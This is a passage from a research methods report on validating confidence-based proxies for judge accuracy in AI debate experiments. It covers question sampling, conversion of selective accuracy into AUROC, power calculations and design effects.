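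The pool also has 68 debates but only four questions. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, so this comparison is between two stories and two others, and the first two may have been easier.

### The dispute over misleading questions

Psychologists have debated how the selection of questions affects confidence since the early 1990s. In a typical experiment, people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence usually exceeds the percentage they get right, and many researchers took this as evidence of a flaw in human reasoning.

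Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed apparent overconfidence to the way questions are selected. They proposed that people who do not know an answer look for a cue. Someone asked which of two German cities is larger might remember that only one has a football team in the top league. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A person who has learned this from experience will choose that city and feel about 91% confident, which is the right level for pairs drawn at random. An experimenter who prefers surprising pairs will pick more of those in which the smaller city has the team, and the same person will look overconfident.

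Their first experiment fitted this account. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage report in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* that people were right on 71.7% of randomly drawn questions about German cities, and their average confidence was 70.8%. On a selected set of general-knowledge questions, they were right 52.9% of the time, and their confidence was 66.7%.

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the selected questions were also much harder, so difficulty alone might explain the difference. Earlier studies had found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence on questions about American states, including two topics on which people were right only about half the time.

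Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) responded in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* by reviewing 130 sets of results. They called a set of questions representative only if the original study had defined a population, such as all the countries in the world, and sampled from it at random. Average confidence was 73% for both selected and representative questions, but accuracy differed. To address the objection about difficulty, they also compared hard sets matched on the share of correct answers.

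| Questions | Sets of results | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 95 | 64% | 9 points |
| Representative | 35 | 72% | 1 point |
| Selected, hard | 29 | 65% | 10 points |
| Representative, hard | 12 | 65% | 5 points |

Juslin and colleagues also argued that much of the hard-easy effect is an artefact. When bad luck lowers the share of correct answers, the questions look harder than they are and people look more overconfident. To remove this link, they measured difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other. They also corrected for the ends of the confidence scale, since someone who is certain can only err by giving a rating that is too low. In data from their own laboratory, a 10-point drop in accuracy was associated with about 6 more points of overconfidence before the corrections. After both corrections, the increase was 2 points, which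 could have been due to chance.

The matched comparison is good evidence that how questions are selected affects calibration, even at equal difficulty, though it includes only 12 hard representative sets. People were still overconfident by 5 points on those sets, so random sampling does not guarantee calibrated judges. In a debate study, an average overconfidence of several points may therefore be due as much to how researchers picked the questions as to the judges.

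### Why misleading questions can reverse the relationship

That dispute concerned calibration. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, shows that the choice of questions can also change whether confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. In an early experiment, he asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages they did not know, such as "tuun" and "luk", with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". People guessed better than chance, and accuracy rose from 53.6% at the lowest level of confidence to 65.9% at the highest. Their ability to tell which guesses were likely to be right was puzzling, since they did not know the languages.

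He then repeated the task with many word pairs that most people would match wrongly. People gave correct answers with more confidence than incorrect ones when the majority was right, and with less confidence when the majority was wrong. When people were evenly divided, confidence was unrelated to correctness. Confidence depended on how popular an answer was, so it had predicted correctness in the first experiment because the popular answer was usually right.

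Koriat explains this by supposing that people think of several considerations, choose the answer that most of them support, and feel more confident the more the considerations agree. Different people draw on mostly the same considerations. In a simple version, each person thinks of three considerations, each of which independently favours answer A with probability 0.7. About 78% of people choose A. All three considerations agree for 44% of those who choose A, but for only 12.5% of those who choose B. If people are confident only when all three agree, the within-question AUROC is 0.66 when A is correct and 0.34 when B is correct.

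The within-question AUROC depends on the share of misleading questions. It is 0.66 with none, 0.59 if a fifth of the questions are misleading, and 0.50 if half are, even though the judges think the same way in each case. Agreement among judges fails as a proxy in the same way, because it also favours the popular answer.

Koriat nevertheless argues for deliberately including unrepresentative questions, because they show what confidence depends on. Researchers can use a random sample to measure how well the proxy works on average, and a separate set of misleading questions to study how it fails. They should report results for the two sets separately and have judges who take no part in the test identify the misleading questions.

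### Drawing the sample

Researchers first define the target population, meaning the questions on which the laboratory wants to use the proxy. The definition should be specific enough that the questions could be listed, such as "questions that a city council referred to its advisers last year" rather than "policy questions". Researchers then need a list of questions with known answers that resembles the target population as closely as possible, such as every claim about city policy that a fact-checking organisation examined over the same period. Using the whole list matters because people who pick questions they find interesting tend to pick surprising ones.

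The idea of sampling tasks as carefully as people goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who complained that his colleagues neglected it. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which he had an experimenter follow a student for four weeks and stop her at random moments to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This gave him 180 situations from ordinary life instead of a few from a laboratory.

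Sampling of this kind does not always change the findings. Dhami and colleagues reviewed nine studies that compared how people judged realistic and artificial cases, and six found a difference. In one of those six, livestock experts seemed to use at least nine features when they rated imaginary pigs with artificially combined traits, but fewer than three when they rated photographs of real pigs. Debate researchers who write claims from a formula should check whether judges treat those claims like ones that people actually make.

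Next, researchers divide the list into strata by topic and difficulty, and sample at random within each stratum. They can draw extra questions from the difficult strata to collect more errors, if they correct for this afterwards. Difficulty estimates should come from a separate panel, for the reasons given earlier. Dropping questions after the test because everyone got them right would unintentionally change the population.

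Correcting for the extra questions means giving each judgment a weight equal to its stratum's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. A difficulty arises with value questions, since nobody can count the errors that would show how hard they are. Researchers can use a substitute that needs no key, such as whether judges disagree before the debate. In this invented example, half the judgments come from questions on which judges mostly agreed beforehand, and a filter keeps verdicts with a confidence of at least 85:

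| Judges before the debate | Judgments | Kept by the filter | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agreed | 100 | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Split | 100 | 40 | 26 (65%) |

Across the whole pool, 80% of the kept verdicts are correct. If judges were split on four fifths of the value questions, the weights would be 0.4 and 1.6, and the estimate would fall to 72%. To reweight AUROC, researchers weight each pair of judgments by the product of the two judgments' weights. Unequal weights reduce precision, so these 200 judgments, if independent, would give about the same precision as 147 with equal weights. Researchers should report the results for each stratum beside the weighted figure, so that a laboratory with a different mix of questions can calculate its own.

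The final step is to hold out whole topics. With ten topics, researchers can choose a confidence threshold on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each topic has been held out once. If they instead choose the threshold using some questions about vaccines and test it on others, the same misconceptions may affect both sets. The variation between topics is as informative as the average. If the true AUROC averages 0.60 across topics with a standard deviation of 0.05, it could easily be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70 on a new topic of the same kind. Researchers need to separate this variation from sampling noise, which will also make the estimates differ when each topic has few judgments.

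### From factual questions to value questions

Even a proxy that works on every held-out topic has been tested only on questions with known answers. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues propose comparing human judgment with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. For those fields, they suggest testing whether people fall for known biases, though they accept that this would miss unknown ones. Their warning is about the accuracy of human judgment, but it applies at least as strongly to proxies, which depend on how that accuracy varies from one judgment to the next.

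Reweighting cannot solve this problem. It corrects for a different mix of topics or difficulty, but it works only if a verdict with a given score in a given stratum is equally likely to be right on factual and value questions. Data from factual questions cannot show whether this is true.

In studies of social beliefs and attitudes, Koriat found that people gave majority responses faster and more confidently than minority ones. Confidence on value questions may therefore mainly reflect how popular an answer is. Confidence predicts accuracy on factual questions because popular answers to them are usually right. Nobody has shown that this is true of value questions, and people in different countries or centuries have been confident of opposite answers to them.

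Researchers can narrow the gap with *bridging questions*, which were open when people argued about them but now have answers. Forecasts that have since resolved are one kind. The best forecasts for this purpose resolve after the judges give their verdicts, so neither human nor AI judges can have seen the outcome. However, a forecast's correctness depends partly on luck. A judge who correctly gives an event a 70% chance, and predicts that it will happen, will still be wrong 30% of the time. This weakens the relationship between any proxy and correctness, so a low AUROC on forecasts is weaker evidence against the proxy than a low AUROC on settled facts.

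The other kind is a dispute that evidence has since settled, such as whether the drug for irregular heartbeats mentioned earlier would save lives. Debaters could argue that question using only evidence from before the trials that revealed the drug's danger, in front of judges who do not know the result. But people remember this dispute because the result was surprising, so a pool of remembered disputes would contain too many misleading questions. Researchers should instead draw from a list made before the results came in, such as a registry of clinical trials. Even then, settled disputes may be easier than those that remain open.

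Many policy questions contain a bridging question, a factual question whose answer can be checked. For example, whether a city should ban cars from its centre depends partly on whether shops would lose trade, which cities that have tried a ban can measure. Judges who don't know the figures could judge a debate about this effect, and researchers could check their verdicts against the measurements. There would still be no answer key for how much lost trade is acceptable in exchange for cleaner air.

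A study that includes ordinary facts, settled disputes and resolved forecasts can compare the proxy's performance across all three. If its AUROC were 0.65 on facts, 0.60 on disputes and 0.51 on forecasts, a laboratory would have little reason to trust the proxy on policy questions about the future, although some of the decline could be due to luck. If AUROC were about 0.62 on all three, using the proxy on the factual side of policy questions would be much easier to defend. The laboratory would still be assuming, without a test, that the proxy works on the value side.

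## Setting the strength of relationship to plan for

Researchers have to decide how strong a relationship the study should be able to detect before they can calculate how many judgments to collect. Published debates with human judges show what strength is realistic, while the useful strength depends on how the laboratory would use the proxy.

### Confidence in three experiments with human judges

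In the 154 debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran at New York University in 2023, judges were right 84% of the time. When they assigned their answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right 88% of the time. Judges chose when to stop, which they did after 2.7 rounds on average. If judges continue until they feel sure, their final confidence will be high in most debates and will vary little.

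Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a paid-study website, and kept 507 after exclusions. Each participant chose between two opposing claims about a little-known technology and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, and answered again. The confidence analysis combined the verdicts of people who judged a debate alone with the pre-discussion verdicts of people who later discussed it in a group. Accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% for judgments with confidence of 75 or more, and 75.0% for the 27.6% of judgments with confidence of 85 or more.

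Liu and colleagues found a very different result in their detective debates. Each of 369 participants read one six-turn debate about a story they had not seen, decided which side was accusing the real culprit, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct choice earned a 50-cent bonus. Just over half chose correctly, but fewer than half of the 107 who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 did.

In the 297 judgments of debates where one side used manipulative rhetoric, more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose that side. The odds rose by 19% for each point of confidence (interval 0% to 42%). At that rate, a judge with a 50% chance of choosing that side at a confidence of 3 would have a 63% chance at 6. The evidence is weak, since the interval reaches zero and this was one of many secondary analyses.

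A fourth experiment with human judges, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, reported Brier scores, which cannot be converted into an AUROC because they depend on calibration as well as ranking.

### Converting selective accuracy into a correlation and an AUROC

The figures from Carro and colleagues are the most useful for planning because they include coverage as well as accuracy. Let a be the overall accuracy (0.613), s the selective accuracy (0.750) and c the coverage (0.276). The conversion treats confidence as either high (85 or more) or low.

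1. The share of all judgments that are both confident and correct is c × s, or 0.207. The share that are confident and wrong is 0.276 − 0.207, or 0.069.
2. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the share both confident and correct would be c × a, or 0.169. The excess, 0.038, is the covariance.
3. The standard deviation of the two-level confidence score is √[c(1 − c)], or 0.447. That of correctness is √[a(1 − a)], or 0.487.
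4. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives a correlation of about 0.17.
5. Of the correct judgments, 0.207/0.613 or 33.8% are confident. Of the incorrect ones, 0.069/0.387 or 17.8% are.
6. With a single threshold, AUROC is 1/2 plus half the difference between those two shares, which is 0.58.

Steps 1 to 4 reduce to one formula,

r = (s − a) × √[c/(1 − c)] / √[a(1 − a)].

Calculating a confidence interval requires the number of judgments. The published percentages are consistent with 217 judgments, of which 133 were correct, and a filter that kept 60, of which 45 were correct. If the judgments were independent, the interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.30 for the correlation and from about 0.52 to 0.64 for the AUROC. The relationship is probably real, but its strength could be anywhere from negligible to fairly useful.

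The AUROC of 0.58 is probably too low for the full 0–100 scale. The two-level score treats ratings of 20 and 84 as the same, so 60% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect judgment are ties. If the underlying scores for correct and incorrect judgments each followed a normal distribution, with the same spread, the same data would give an AUROC of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.24.

Differences in question difficulty, by contrast, can make confidence look more useful for comparing judges than it is, because the calculation pools judgments on many claims. Suppose that 27.6% of the judgments concerned easier claims, on which everyone was highly confident and 75% were right, and that the rest concerned harder claims, on which nobody was highly confident and 56% were right. The correlation would be exactly the same, but confidence would not help in choosing between two judges of the same claim.

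One result from the experiment hints that, among judges of the same claim, the more confident ones are right more often. The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and compared a majority vote with a vote weighted by confidence. The majority was right in 45 groups and the weighted vote in 47. Weighting can change the outcome only when one confident judge outweighs two hesitant ones, so a net gain of two groups is in the right direction, but it is far too small to rely on.

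The same formula gives a correlation for the New York debates if we assume a value for coverage, the share of debates that judges finished with at least 95% confidence. The correlation would be 0.07 at 30% coverage, 0.11 at 50%, and 0.17 at 70%. In the detective debates, at most 53 of the 107 most confident judges were right, so the correlation at that threshold was −0.03 or lower.

### Why the results may differ

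Chance could explain some of the gap between 0.17 and −0.03. If the true correlations were equal and all the judgments were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. But the detective debates covered only four stories, so the uncertainty is greater than that calculation allows.

Differences between the stories are a better explanation. Among the 242 judges whose written reasons the researchers analysed, accuracy on the four stories was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. Koriat's work on misleading questions suggests that people are more confident when they choose the popular answer. Confidence would then have been higher for correct verdicts on the first two stories, about equal for both verdicts on the third, and higher for incorrect verdicts on the fourth. Pooling the stories could easily give a correlation near zero. The manipulative rhetoric probably weakened the relationship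 further.

The judges of the New York debates had a reason to report confidence carefully, because it determined their score, and they had plenty of practice. Limited variation in their confidence may have hidden the benefit, since most of their verdicts were right and many were probably given with confidence near the top of the scale. Some of their confident errors may also have been errors in the answer key. In 13% of the debates that judges got wrong, Michael and colleagues concluded that the question rested on a false assumption or that the official answer was plainly wrong.

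Prior beliefs also complicate the comparison. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who judged a debate alone and began with the mistaken general belief were right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 70. Those who began with the accurate belief were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 66. Because the less accurate group was more confident, the correlation between confidence and accuracy in that condition is lower, and a pool in which fewer people start out wrong might give a higher correlation.

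A laboratory should therefore rely most on the experiment whose questions and judges most resemble its own. If it expects judges to be misled on a large share of questions, even 0.17 is an optimistic correlation to plan for.

### How choices made after seeing the data exaggerate a relationship

Trying several thresholds and reporting the best one will overstate how well the proxy predicts accuracy. Suppose a proxy is unrelated to accuracy, judges are right 61.3% of the time, and three thresholds keep 100, 50 and 25 judgments. Each threshold has an expected selective accuracy of 61.3%, but the highest of the three will average about 65%. The strictest threshold often gives the highest accuracy because accuracy among 25 judgments varies so much by chance.

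Selective reporting has a larger effect. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and researchers report the result for confidence only when the correlation's interval excludes zero. With 217 independent judgments, the estimate would need to be above about 0.13, which would happen in fewer than a third of studies. The reported estimates would average about 0.18, close to the 0.17 in the published data. Nothing suggests that Carro and colleagues reported their result in this way, but other teams may have looked at confidence, found no clear relationship and left it out.

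The detective debates show how a proxy picked after the fact can look better than it is. Liu and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons into eight categories. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The sorting needed no answer key, so this could serve as a label-free proxy. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.26 by the formula above, higher than that of confidence in any of the three experiments. Nearly all of this correlation comes from one story, about a stolen necklace, where 85% of the judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest. In the story with the highest accuracy, judges who cited physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% against 76%). Liu and colleagues warn that differences between the stories limit what this result can show.

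Researchers who base a plan on a published estimate should assume a weaker relationship than the one reported, unless the original team fixed the proxy and threshold in advance.

### The smallest relationship worth detecting

A published estimate describes how well a proxy performed in one experiment, but a laboratory also needs to know whether a relationship of that size would be useful. The table therefore gives the selective accuracy of a filter at each AUROC, assuming that the scores of correct and incorrect judgments follow normal distributions with the same spread.

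| AUROC | Judges 60% accurate, keep half | Judges 60% accurate, keep a quarter | Judges 80% accurate, keep half | Judges 80% accurate, keep a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 63% | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| 0.60 | 67% | 71% | 85% | 87% |
| 0.65 | 70% | 76% | 87% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 74% | 81% | 89% | 92% |

At an AUROC of 0.55, discarding three quarters of the verdicts raises accuracy by only 5 percentage points when judges are right 60% of the time, and by 3 when they are right 80% of the time. Few laboratories would discard that many verdicts for so small a gain. At an AUROC of 0.60, the gains are 11 and 7 points, which might be worthwhile.

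The laboratory could also spend the money on more judges. A filter that keeps a quarter of the verdicts uses four judgments for every one it keeps. With three independent judges per question, a majority vote would be right 65% of the time if each judge were right 60% of the time, and 90% of the time if each were right 80% of the time. It would also answer every question. To match the vote's accuracy, the filter needs an AUROC of about 0.55 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. Real judges make some of the same errors, so a majority vote will usually be less accurate than this, and the target AUROC can be a little lower.

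The within-question AUROC is the relevant figure for choosing between two judges who disagree. If it is 0.60, the more confident judge will be right about 60% of the time. A third judge who is right 60% of the time on such questions would do just as well, but would require another judgment. A within-question AUROC of 0.52 would barely improve on chance.

An AUROC of 0.60 is a sensible default for the smallest relationship worth detecting. It falls within the 0.58 to 0.64 range implied by the claims about technology, and it is roughly where a filter starts to be useful. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 when half the judgments are correct and 0.14 when 80% are. A laboratory with very accurate judges might reasonably choose 0.65. A laboratory might choose 0.55 if it can apply a proxy with no extra work and each error has serious consequences, but it would need a much larger study.

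The pooled human data are a poor guide to the within-question AUROC, which could be much lower. Researchers planning a within-question test can keep 0.60 as the value that would be useful, but they should not assume the proxy is likely to reach it.

These figures all concern verdicts under one protocol. For choosing between protocols, a correlation between average proxy scores and accuracies is worth detecting only if it would noticeably improve the choice. Even with a correlation of 0.3, the protocol with the higher average score is the more accurate of two only about 60% of the time.

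### Using a modest proxy to save labels

A proxy too weak to replace the answer key can still make an estimate more precise. Debate researchers can do this with *prediction-powered estimation*, which Gao and colleagues used to compare translation systems. It needs some labelled questions (ones with known answers) and many more unlabelled ones.

For each question, let D be the difference in correctness between the two protocols and G the difference in proxy score. Researchers have both D and G on n labelled questions and only G on N unlabelled ones. They estimate the difference in judge accuracy as

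average D on labelled questions + λ × (average G on unlabelled questions − average G on labelled questions),

where λ is a number that sets how much weight the proxy gets.

Suppose debate is 8 points more accurate than consultancy on the labelled questions, and confidence is 3 points higher. On the much larger unlabelled set, confidence is only 1 point higher, so the labelled questions seem to have favoured debate by chance. With λ = 0.5, the estimated accuracy difference becomes 8 + 0.5 × (1 − 3), or 7 points.

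If both sets are random samples from the same population, the two averages of G have the same expected value, so the correction adds no bias for any fixed λ. This holds even if the proxy is overconfident or favours the wrong protocol. Estimates from the proxy alone can be biased. When Gao and colleagues built 95% intervals from an AI metric's scores without human ratings, the intervals were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

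The best choice of λ is Cov(D, G) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(G)]. If ρ is the correlation between D and G, the variance of the estimate is then

[Var(D)/n] × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)].

When N is much larger than n, the last fraction is close to 1 and the proxy reduces the variance by a share ρ². Researchers can then reach the same precision with a fraction ρ² fewer labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derived this rule of thumb for planning studies in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. A correlation of 0.2 saves 4% of the labels, a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%, and saving half requires a correlation of about 0.7. If there are only as many unlabelled questions as labelled ones, the reduction in variance is half as large, or 2% for a correlation of 0.2 and 4.5% for 0.3.

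The correlation of 0.17 from the confidence data relates confidence to correctness under one protocol, so it should not go straight into this rule. At that correlation, using confidence would save about 3% of the labels needed to estimate that protocol's accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that when the outcome and the score both have two levels, no other asymptotically unbiased estimator can extract more from the same data.

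A comparison of protocols depends on the correlation between the paired differences in proxy score and correctness, which can be much higher or lower than the correlation within each protocol. A proxy that reflects only how easy a question is will give the same score under both protocols, so G will be zero on every question and the proxy will save nothing, however well it predicts correctness within each protocol. A proxy that detects when one protocol has helped a judge more than the other could save more than its correlation within each protocol suggests.

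Collecting the proxy on unlabelled questions also costs money. Suppose a comparison would need 400 labelled questions without a proxy. With a correlation of 0.3 and 4,000 unlabelled questions, it would need 367. To avoid labelling 33 questions, the team would have to run 4,000 extra debates and 4,000 extra consultancies and pay people to judge them all. The method suits proxies from cheap AI judges on questions that each take an expert hours to answer. It makes little sense when the proxy is human confidence and the questions already have answers.

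Small samples need some care because researchers usually estimate λ from the same labelled questions they use to compare the protocols. In simulations with few labelled examples, Gao and colleagues found that the standard test's false positive rate could exceed its nominal 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, was more reliable, though it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically around their averages.

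The method also fails if the unlabelled questions come from a different population than the labelled ones. For example, a team might label factual questions, use value questions as the unlabelled set, and find that debate raises confidence more on the value questions. The formula would then adjust the accuracy estimate as if that difference were sampling error, when it comes from the type of question.

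## Calculating how many questions, judges and protocols are needed

An AUROC of 0.60 is the default for the smallest relationship worth detecting. Detecting it takes about 400 judgments if judges are right 80% of the time and no two judgments share a question or a judge. Real studies reuse questions and judges, so they need more.

### Independent judgments

For a correlation r, the calculation uses Fisher's transformation,

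z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

The standard error of a correlation depends on its true value, but the standard error of z is always about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of judgments. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a relationship when the estimated z is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the true z must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all (2.8016 before rounding). Setting z = 2.80/√(n − 3) and solving for n gives

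n = 3 + (2.80/z)².

For 90% power, 3.24 replaces 2.80.

| True correlation | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 1,047 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 259 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 113 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of judgments.

The same reasoning works for AUROC. If a is the share of correct judgments, the variance of the AUROC of an uninformative proxy with few ties is about 1/[12na(1 − a)]. For a true AUROC of θ, 80% power therefore takes

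n = 2.80² / [12a(1 − a)(θ − 0.5)²].

| True AUROC | Judges 60% accurate | Judges 80% accurate | Judges 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,091 | 1,636 | 2,907 |
| 0.60 | 273 | 409 | 727 |
| 0.65 | 122 | 182 | 323 |
| 0.70 | 69 | 103 | 182 |

The 409 judgments in the middle column would include about 82 errors. At 80% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of 0.14. Fisher's formula gives 399 judgments for that correlation, so the two methods agree well.

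Comparing two proxies on the same judgments can take more data than testing either alone. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) lists the correlation between the tests among the factors that determine the design. In the earlier comparison of confidence (0.60) with agreement (0.66), 80% power would take about 920 judgments if the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5 and about 370 if it were 0.8.

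#### Planning for a narrow interval

Some laboratories want to know how good a proxy is, not just whether it beats chance. They can choose the half-width h of the 95% interval and solve for n:

n = (1.96/h)² / [12a(1 − a)].

At 80% judge accuracy, estimating a proxy's AUROC with an interval of ±0.05 requires 800 judgments. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) give a more exact formula, which takes the true AUROC into account, in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*. If the true AUROC is 0.60, their formula gives 760 judgments.

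Calibration needs more data, especially when the proxy is weak. For a calibrated score, their formula for the variance of the calibration slope is

[1 / (2a(1 − a)x²) + 2] / n,

where x is the point on the standard normal curve with a share θ of the area below it. As θ approaches 0.5, x approaches zero and the variance grows without limit. At an AUROC of 0.60 and 80% accuracy, estimating the slope to within ±0.3 takes about 2,160 judgments. In their medical examples, where 10% of patients have the outcome, the slope is the more expensive target at an AUROC of 0.64 (2,020 patients against 1,340) but the cheaper one at 0.80 (510 against 840).

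A full calibration curve is even harder to estimate. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 COVID-19 patients. For patients given a 90% risk, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. A common rule of thumb for such curves is at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it. Riley and colleagues prefer to simulate curves at the planned sample size and check whether they are close enough together in the range that affects decisions. A debate laboratory that keeps only verdicts rated 85 or higher could check how close the curves are in that range.

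### Several judgments on the same question

Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, which here is the correlation between the correctness of two judges of the same question. It equals the variance of true accuracy across questions divided by a(1 − a). If accuracy averages 80% and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, ρ is 0.3. With m judges per question, the design effect is

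1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For five judges and ρ = 0.3 it is 2.2, so 400 judgments on 80 questions carry the information of about 182 independent ones.

Uneven numbers of judges per question increase the design effect. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a stroke study, uses a version of the formula that replaces m with m(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. If half the questions had two judges and half had eight, the mean would still be five, but the design effect would rise to 2.74 and the 400 judgments would provide as much information as 146 independent ones.

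The full correction applies to a proxy that has the same value for every judgment on a question, such as the share of a separate panel that agrees on the answer. To detect an AUROC of 0.60 with such a proxy, researchers need 409 × 2.2, or about 900, judgments on 180 questions.

Individual confidence varies among judges of the same question, so it needs a smaller correction. A rough formula is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ × ρ(S),

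where ρ(S) is the intraclass correlation of the scores. If ρ(S) is 0.2, the design effect is 1.24, and 400 judgments are worth about 323. This assumes that confidence has the same relationship with correctness on every question. If misleading questions reverse the relationship, the true design effect is larger.

Medical researchers apply the simple version to AUROC too. In *Comparison of an AI-enabled single-lead ECG monitor and point-of-care testing*, 29 dialysis patients supplied 231 pairs of measurements. An intraclass correlation of 0.262 gave a design effect of 2.82 and an effective sample of 82. The study still had ample power because the expected AUROC was 0.913. The same effective sample would not give a debate study ample power if its expected AUROC were 0.60.

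Judges form groups as well. For an estimate of judge accuracy, if each judge gives k judgments and the correctness of two judgments by the same judge has a correlation of ρ(J), the design effect becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ + (k − 1)ρ(J).

Suppose 20 judges each supply 20 of the 400 judgments, and ρ(J) is 0.05. The design effect is then 3.15, so the 400 judgments are equivalent to 127 independent ones. With 40 judges, they would be equivalent to 151. For a confidence proxy, the judge term also depends on how much ratings cluster by judge, which can be a lot because some people give high ratings to everything.

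Questions can also belong to groups, for example when several are about the same story. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (Bay, Glynn and colleagues, 2023) extends intervals for AUROC to three levels, such as eyes within people within families. In a debate study, the levels could be judgments within questions within topics.

### Why more judges cannot replace more questions

If a study's questions are fixed, adding judges raises power only up to a ceiling. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain this for psychology experiments in which people respond to "targets" such as faces or words. An infinite number of participants would show exactly how people respond to the faces in the study, but those faces would still be a small sample of all faces. In one example, a study tests for a medium-sized difference between two sets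 of faces. With eight faces in total, accounting for 30% of the variance in responses, power levels off at about 20%, and with 32 faces it levels off at about 70%. They cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets.

The table applies this to a debate study with 47 questions. It assumes a proxy with one score per question, a correlation of 0.3 between that score and the question's true accuracy, and an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The last column gives the power if researchers spread the same number of judgments over new questions, with one judge per question.

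| Judges per question | Total judgments | Power with 47 questions | Power with a new question for each judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 235 | 39% | 71% |
| 20 | 940 | 49% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 4,700 | 53% | Over 99% |
| No limit | No limit | 54% | n/a |

Going from one judge to five doubles the power, because the accuracy of a question is very uncertain when only one person has judged it. After that, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 47 questions. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, describe the same pattern for participants who complete many trials. The variance of participants' averages is

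(variance between participants) + (variance within participants) / (number of trials),

and extra trials shrink only the second term. In a gambling task with data from 504 people, raising the number of trials from 5 to 40 halved the number of people needed, from 400 to 200. Going from 40 trials to 100 gained little.

#### How 953 judgments can rest on 47 questions

The main human experiment by Khan and colleagues has almost exactly the dimensions of the third row. They gave 21 judges the same batch of 47 questions, which would make 987 judgments, and collected 953, of which 161 were wrong. Each judgment came under one of four protocols: debate or consultancy, with or without the judge taking part in the discussion. Each question therefore has about 20 judgments, with four to eight under each protocol. (The paper is inconsistent about the label of this question set, and uses one of its two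 labels elsewhere for a set of 153, but its list of experiments records 953 judgments on 47 questions.)

If we assume an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 6.8. For a proxy with one score per question, the 953 judgments would be worth about 141 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges on the same 47 questions could not raise that number above 47/0.3, or about 157.

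A test within one protocol has fewer judgments. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, 65% of verdicts had a confidence of at least 75%, and these were 94% accurate, against 88% for all verdicts. By the conversion used earlier, that is an encouraging correlation of about 0.25. But a quarter of the 953 judgments is only about 240, with about 29 errors. If the judgments were independent, the interval for the correlation would run from 0.13 to 0.37, but they are not, and a few misleading questions could account for many of the errors.

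#### When more judges per question do help

Studies of how to spend a fixed rating budget mostly favour more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared ways of rating translation systems and found that one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined an AI system answering a standard knowledge test. Items accounted for 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use every available item before varying the prompt wording. Repeating identical calls was a poor use of the budget. A laboratory with an AI judge could likewise add questions first and prompt wordings second, unless it is testing repeat stability as a proxy.

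*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) came to the opposite conclusion. In its simulations of ratings for toxic or offensive text, five to ten responses per item were often too few, and for a fixed budget as many as 100 per item could work best. The conclusions differ because the paper treats the truth about an item as the whole distribution of people's ratings, which takes many people to estimate. In a validation study the answer key supplies the truth, so this argument applies to measuring agreement but not correctness. Two or three judges give only a crude estimate of how far people agree on a question.

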